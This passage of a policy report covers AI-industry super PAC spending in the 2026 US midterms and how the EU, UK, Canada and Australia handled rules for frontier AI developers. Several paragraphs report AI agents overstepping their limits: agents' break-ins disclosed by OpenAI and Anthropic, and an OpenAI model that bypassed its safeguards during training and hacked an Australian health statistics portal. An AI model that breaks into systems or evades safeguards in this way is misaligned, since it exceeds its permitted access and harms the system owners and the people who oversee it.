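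Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm. Anthropic (2026) says the nonprofit can't use the money to influence any candidate's election. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's super PAC, which can try to influence elections. The restriction on Anthropic's money may matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for the group's policy work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

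NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's at over $63 million, a figure Public First supplied. Stan cites an independent tracker that counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores finished second. CNBC reports that Leading the Future opposed him largely because he had pushed for the stricter version of the act. The group supported the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken.

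The networks had mixed results in other races:

| Candidate | State | Main spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina | $4.8 million in support, from committees linked to Leading the Future | Lost |
| Scott Wiener (D) | California | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina | Over $1.6 million in support, from Public First | Won |
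| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana | $590,428 in support, from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida | Over $300,000 in support, from Leading the Future | Won |

The figures for Foushee and Moskowitz come from *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. The figure for Wiener comes from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. NDTV Profit gives a lower figure for Graham, $4.1 million.

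### What the results can show

Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. That doesn't mean Leading the Future's money changed more votes, because it spent heavily on safe seats, where its candidates were likely to win anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

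The national swing to the Democrats also makes it impossible to tell from Graham's result whether the $4.8 million helped her a little, made no difference, or hurt her by tying her to an unpopular industry. Republicans did badly across the country, and she lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

The Bores race is more informative because it was a contested primary, where the national swing mattered less. It at least shows that spending almost twice as much as the other side doesn't guarantee a win. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected AI safety rules.

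Leading the Future also lost support over its campaign against Bores. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Another major donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from the group in October.

Winning candidates also don't always do what their supporters want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds in his successful campaign for governor of Florida, but he then backed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

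Campaign money can still affect legislation without changing who wins. An $8 million campaign against a legislator who wrote an AI law may discourage others from writing one, and election results wouldn't show that effect. But Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help, so legislators can also see that writing such a law doesn't have to end their careers.

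Opponents of a bill also need fewer allies than its supporters do, since 41 senators can block it.

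## How the approach fared in the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia

In 2023 and 2024 the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia all considered special duties for companies that develop the most capable AI models. Only the EU enacted them, and in the other three the plans stalled before legislators voted on them.

### How the EU got a second tier

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, regulated uses of AI such as hiring and border control but had no specific rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament adopted a position in June 2023 that would have required the developer of any foundation model, large or small, to assess and reduce the model's risks and register it in an EU database.

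Spain, which led the negotiations for the member states in late 2023, suggested light duties for most foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models of any size, and a negotiating meeting in November broke up over the issue. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" in a joint paper that month. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of their models, but at first nobody would fine them for breaking a code.

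France and Germany each had a local company in mind. France had Mistral, a Paris startup less than a year old with a former French digital minister, Cédric O, as an adviser, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both companies argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have basic duties, and providers of models above the 10^25 threshold would normally have heavier duties too.

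The second tier let both sides claim success. Parliament got binding duties backed by fines. The three governments got a threshold far above any model Mistral had published, lighter paperwork for most open-source models below it, and codes of practice that companies could use to show compliance. President Macron still complained a few days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented. France held out until 2 February 2024, when the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

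Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Its core support came from the centre-right European People's Party, the Socialists and Democrats, the liberals of Renew Europe, and the Greens, which together held about 490 of the 705 seats. Even if all their members voted for it, at least 30 votes in favor must have come from the conservatives, the far right, the Left group or members without a group.

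This is the widest cross-party vote for any law discussed here, but members were voting on the whole Act. Those who cared mainly about limits on police facial recognition, which took up much of the December talks, had to accept or reject the model rules along with everything else.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The rules for general-purpose models have since remained in place despite considerable pressure. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code of practice. In July more than 40 European chief executives, including Mistral's, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused, and the duties for new general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act.

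Companies did win a delay for the rules on risky uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, known as the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that banks use to judge loan applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI and Google got no delay for their largest models, because the two tiers stayed in place and on 2 August the Commission gained its power to fine the models' providers.

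The high-risk rules depended on technical standards that weren't ready, whereas the code of practice for general-purpose models had been finished for a year. Narrow rules may also last longer because they attract less opposition.

### Labour's promise

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Conservative government had said in February 2024 that developers of highly capable general-purpose systems would eventually need binding requirements, but that it was too early to write them. The two main parties disagreed more about timing than about the principle.

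Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, more than enough to pass a bill without other parties' support. But in the King's Speech that month, which sets out plans for legislation, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and named no bill.

The first long delay came early in 2025. The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* (2025) cited Labour sources who said ministers had expected to publish a bill before Christmas but now feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June the government was planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, over which it had just fought the House of Lords for months. That bill would have to wait for another session of Parliament.

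Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026, around the time that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins. On 7 September his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament how the government was responding to them. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) listed £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, along with cybersecurity guidance and several other measures, but it did not include a frontier AI bill.

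Narayan also told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. That could be an argument against a new law, if the only problem is that people didn't take precautions they already knew they should, but it could equally be an argument for a law requiring those precautions. One of the incidents happened at AISI, the government's own testing body, so a law that applied only to large companies would not have covered it.

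At Labour's conference a few weeks later, Narayan gave another reason for not legislating. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, because it lacked the electricity and data centers to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

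John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but the training isn't banned. The argument also doesn't apply to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK. A frontier developer could likewise avoid British copyright law by training abroad and still have millions of British customers.

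### The campaign in Parliament

Outside the government, politicians from all the main parties supported legislation. ControlAI, a campaign group concerned about extinction from AI, asked parliamentarians to endorse a statement. It warned that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security, and called on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 people had signed, including Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat politicians. Some sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

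ControlAI then published a much more drastic letter, dated 11 September 2026, asking Burnham to back a bill to ban artificial superintelligence in the UK and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek an international agreement. More than 70 MPs and peers signed, including 15 former ministers, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included Labour's John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster, who once led Northern Ireland's government, and members of the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

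The earlier statement is better evidence of support for regulating the largest developers first. Someone might want OpenAI to publish its safety tests without wanting to ban any kind of system, and someone who wants a ban might consider safety reports a distraction. Both statements also had few signatories. Seventy is only about 5% of the members of the two Houses.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a ten-minute speech for a new law. Such bills rarely get further without the government's help, and the government said this one was not the right approach. Its next debate was due on 13 November. On 19 November, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru opened what Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the chamber's first debate on the subject, which suggests that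 the bill had not been debated as planned. Lake's demands included binding rules for the most powerful systems, but a backbench debate can only put pressure on ministers and can't make law.

Other parliamentarians wanted a broader law. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from several parties and both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had already proposed a bill to create an AI authority. These plans would cover everyday harms such as biased hiring software, but they would also regulate thousands of organisations that the manifesto's promise did not cover.

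These demands show that Parliament wants action on AI but hasn't agreed on what to do.

### A clause in the cyber bill

Narayan sounded more willing to legislate in his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but argued that laws achieve little unless the state has the expertise to enforce them. As an example, he said Parliament's early laws on child labor in the Industrial Revolution failed until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833, which had only four inspectors at first.

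The comparison with the factory inspectors helps the case for AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists. The government promised it another £120 million later that month, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But AISI depends on companies agreeing to give it access, whereas the factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, criticised the October plans for offering "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Her complaint was fair when she made it, but within days the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords and covers essential services such as energy, health and water.

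People read the clause very differently. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, have their models tested, and penalize those that refuse. If an energy company used an AI model, Smith argues, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause does too little. He describes it as a power to gather information after an incident that involves a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and says that reporting a near miss would be voluntary. When MPs debated the bill in late November, the minister could not immediately give an example of what the clause would catch. (Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he would benefit from stricter rules.)

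On either reading, the clause doesn't fulfil the 2024 promise. Coverage depends on a connection to an essential service, regardless of the developer's size or the power of its model. The clause might therefore cover a small firm whose agent schedules repairs for a water company, while a frontier developer that kept its best model in-house might fall outside it.

Smith also warns that regulation can cause Britain to lose access to new models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. A frontier law can't explain the UK figure, because Britain doesn't have one. Companies may have been worried about privacy or online-safety law, or may have launched at home first. The AI Act could explain some of the extra four percentage points in the EU, but the EU also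 has other digital laws that Britain lacks.

By the end of November Burnham had become much more worried. AISI wrote to him that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed the high uncertainty. He read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he also told them he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had.

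Burnham's main answer was a proposed international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will sign in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. The second and third resemble duties in SB 53 and the Illinois law. In the meantime, Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent, but no law requires them to be. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, notes that his timetable could change dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

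### Canada's lost bill

Canada started earlier than Britain. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill, C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The act would have set duties for "high-impact" systems but left the government to define that term later by regulation. Opposition MPs and many expert witnesses complained that they couldn't judge a law whose scope was still undecided.

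In late 2023 Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed the high-impact uses, such as decisions about hiring, and added separate duties for general-purpose systems. The amendments brought developers of the largest models into the bill, but they also covered smaller general-purpose developers and had no threshold like California's. Meanwhile, Canada had a voluntary code for companies that developed or managed advanced generative AI.

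The House of Commons committee that examined C-27 spent much of 2024 stuck on the privacy sections. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended Parliament until March. C-27 lapsed, along with all other unfinished government bills, before the committee had reached the AI part.

Mark Carney's government could have brought the AI part back after the Liberals won the election that April. Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and concentrate on the economic benefits. He didn't rule out new rules, but he pointed out that the United States and China did not want constraints, which made it hard for Canada to act alone.

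The reaction to C-27 offers little evidence of whether Canadian parties would support a rule limited to frontier developers. Critics disliked the bill's vague definitions, its privacy tribunal and the lack of consultation, and a short bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have avoided most of those objections. Cohere, the best-known Canadian developer of language models, would also have been far below that threshold. But a Conservative who objected to C-27 because it was vague might dislike a precise bill too.

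### Australia's guardrails

Australia came closer to considering a compute threshold. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, published a proposal for ten mandatory "guardrails", including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. They would have applied to high-risk uses of AI and to general-purpose models. The government asked the public how to decide which of those models were risky enough to be covered, and suggested 10^25 or 10^26 operations as possible thresholds.

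Two months later a Senate committee examined the subject, and its Labor majority recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI that would explicitly cover general-purpose models. The two senators from the conservative Coalition disagreed with parts of the report, particularly a recommendation to treat AI that affects people at work as high-risk. They thought AI's threat to cybersecurity, national security and democratic institutions was more serious than its threat to the creative industries. The Greens thought the report didn't go far enough.

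Judging by their comments, the Coalition senators may be more open to a frontier law than their disagreement suggests. A law about hacking and biological weapons that left employers alone would address the dangers they took most seriously and avoid the recommendation they rejected. But this is an inference from one committee's discussion of a much broader law, and it isn't evidence that the Coalition would vote for a narrow one.

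Labor won again in May 2025, but Husic lost his ministerial post. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. It recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had checked whether existing laws left any gaps. In December the government published a National AI Plan without the guardrails. It chose to rely on existing laws and set up an AI safety institute.

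In September 2026, news emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government portal for health statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*, Narayan said in his October speech that the Australian government knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider breach.

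The Australian Parliament responded with an inquiry. The case poses a problem for the policy the government had chosen nine months earlier. Existing law might let Australia punish a break-in, but it doesn't require a developer in San Francisco to test its safeguards or tell the Australian government when they fail. The dropped guardrails might not have helped either, because they were mainly meant for AI that companies supplied or used in Australia, and this model was still in training. Australia would need a rule that applied to a company's training runs abroad, perhaps as a condition of selling any of its models in the country.

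### Why only the EU has a law

| | Declared support | Law on the most capable models | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 523 of 618 votes, including abstentions | Yes | A high threshold settled most of the dispute over investment |
| United Kingdom | Manifesto promise; more than 100 signatories | No | Alignment with the US, then a widening scope |
| Canada | Government bill; parties divided | No | Lack of time, then a change of priorities |
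| Australia | Government proposal; Labor and Greens senators | No | Fear of slowing growth and investment |

Lack of time explains the outcome only in Canada, and only until the spring of 2025. Labour has had a large majority in Britain since July 2024, and it got an AI clause into the cyber bill within weeks of ministers wanting one. In the EU, a shortage of time helped, because negotiators knew that the June 2024 election would interrupt their work and both sides had already spent more than two years on the Act.

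Fear of losing investment appeared in all four places, so it can't explain the different results by itself. France and Germany wanted to protect certain companies, and the EU overcame the fear by exempting those companies from the heaviest duties. Canada and Australia could have done the same even more easily, because neither had a company near the frontier. But both governments had put the rules for general-purpose models in a package with rules for employers, banks and other users of AI, and when they gave up the package, they gave up the rules for models too. Britain started with only the rules for models, then delayed them to add copyright.

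The evidence of American pressure is strongest for Britain, though it's mostly indirect. Labour sources told the Guardian in 2025 that ministers wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that in 2026 the administration cut off foreign testing bodies from frontier models. AISI regained its access only after weeks of work with the developers and the US government, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Ministers now know that Washington can take this access away, though nobody has shown that Washington made it conditional on Britain having no frontier law.

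American pressure has also changed Canadian policy, though over a different law. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on digital services, and Carney withdrew the tax two days later. That would give an AI minister reason to be careful about putting new duties on five American companies. There is much less evidence that American pressure influenced Australia, and the Productivity Commission's advice is enough to explain what the government did.

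American pressure didn't stop the EU, partly because the Act was already law when Trump returned to office. The EU's market of about 450 million people is also much harder to abandon than Britain's 70 million, Canada's 40 million or Australia's 28 million.

Burnham's proposed compact would avoid this problem, since a company can't easily leave the whole G20. But the United States is a member, and nearly all the companies the compact is meant to restrain are American. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If Trump won't sign, Britain will have to decide whether to regulate the handful of companies by itself, as Labour promised in 2024.
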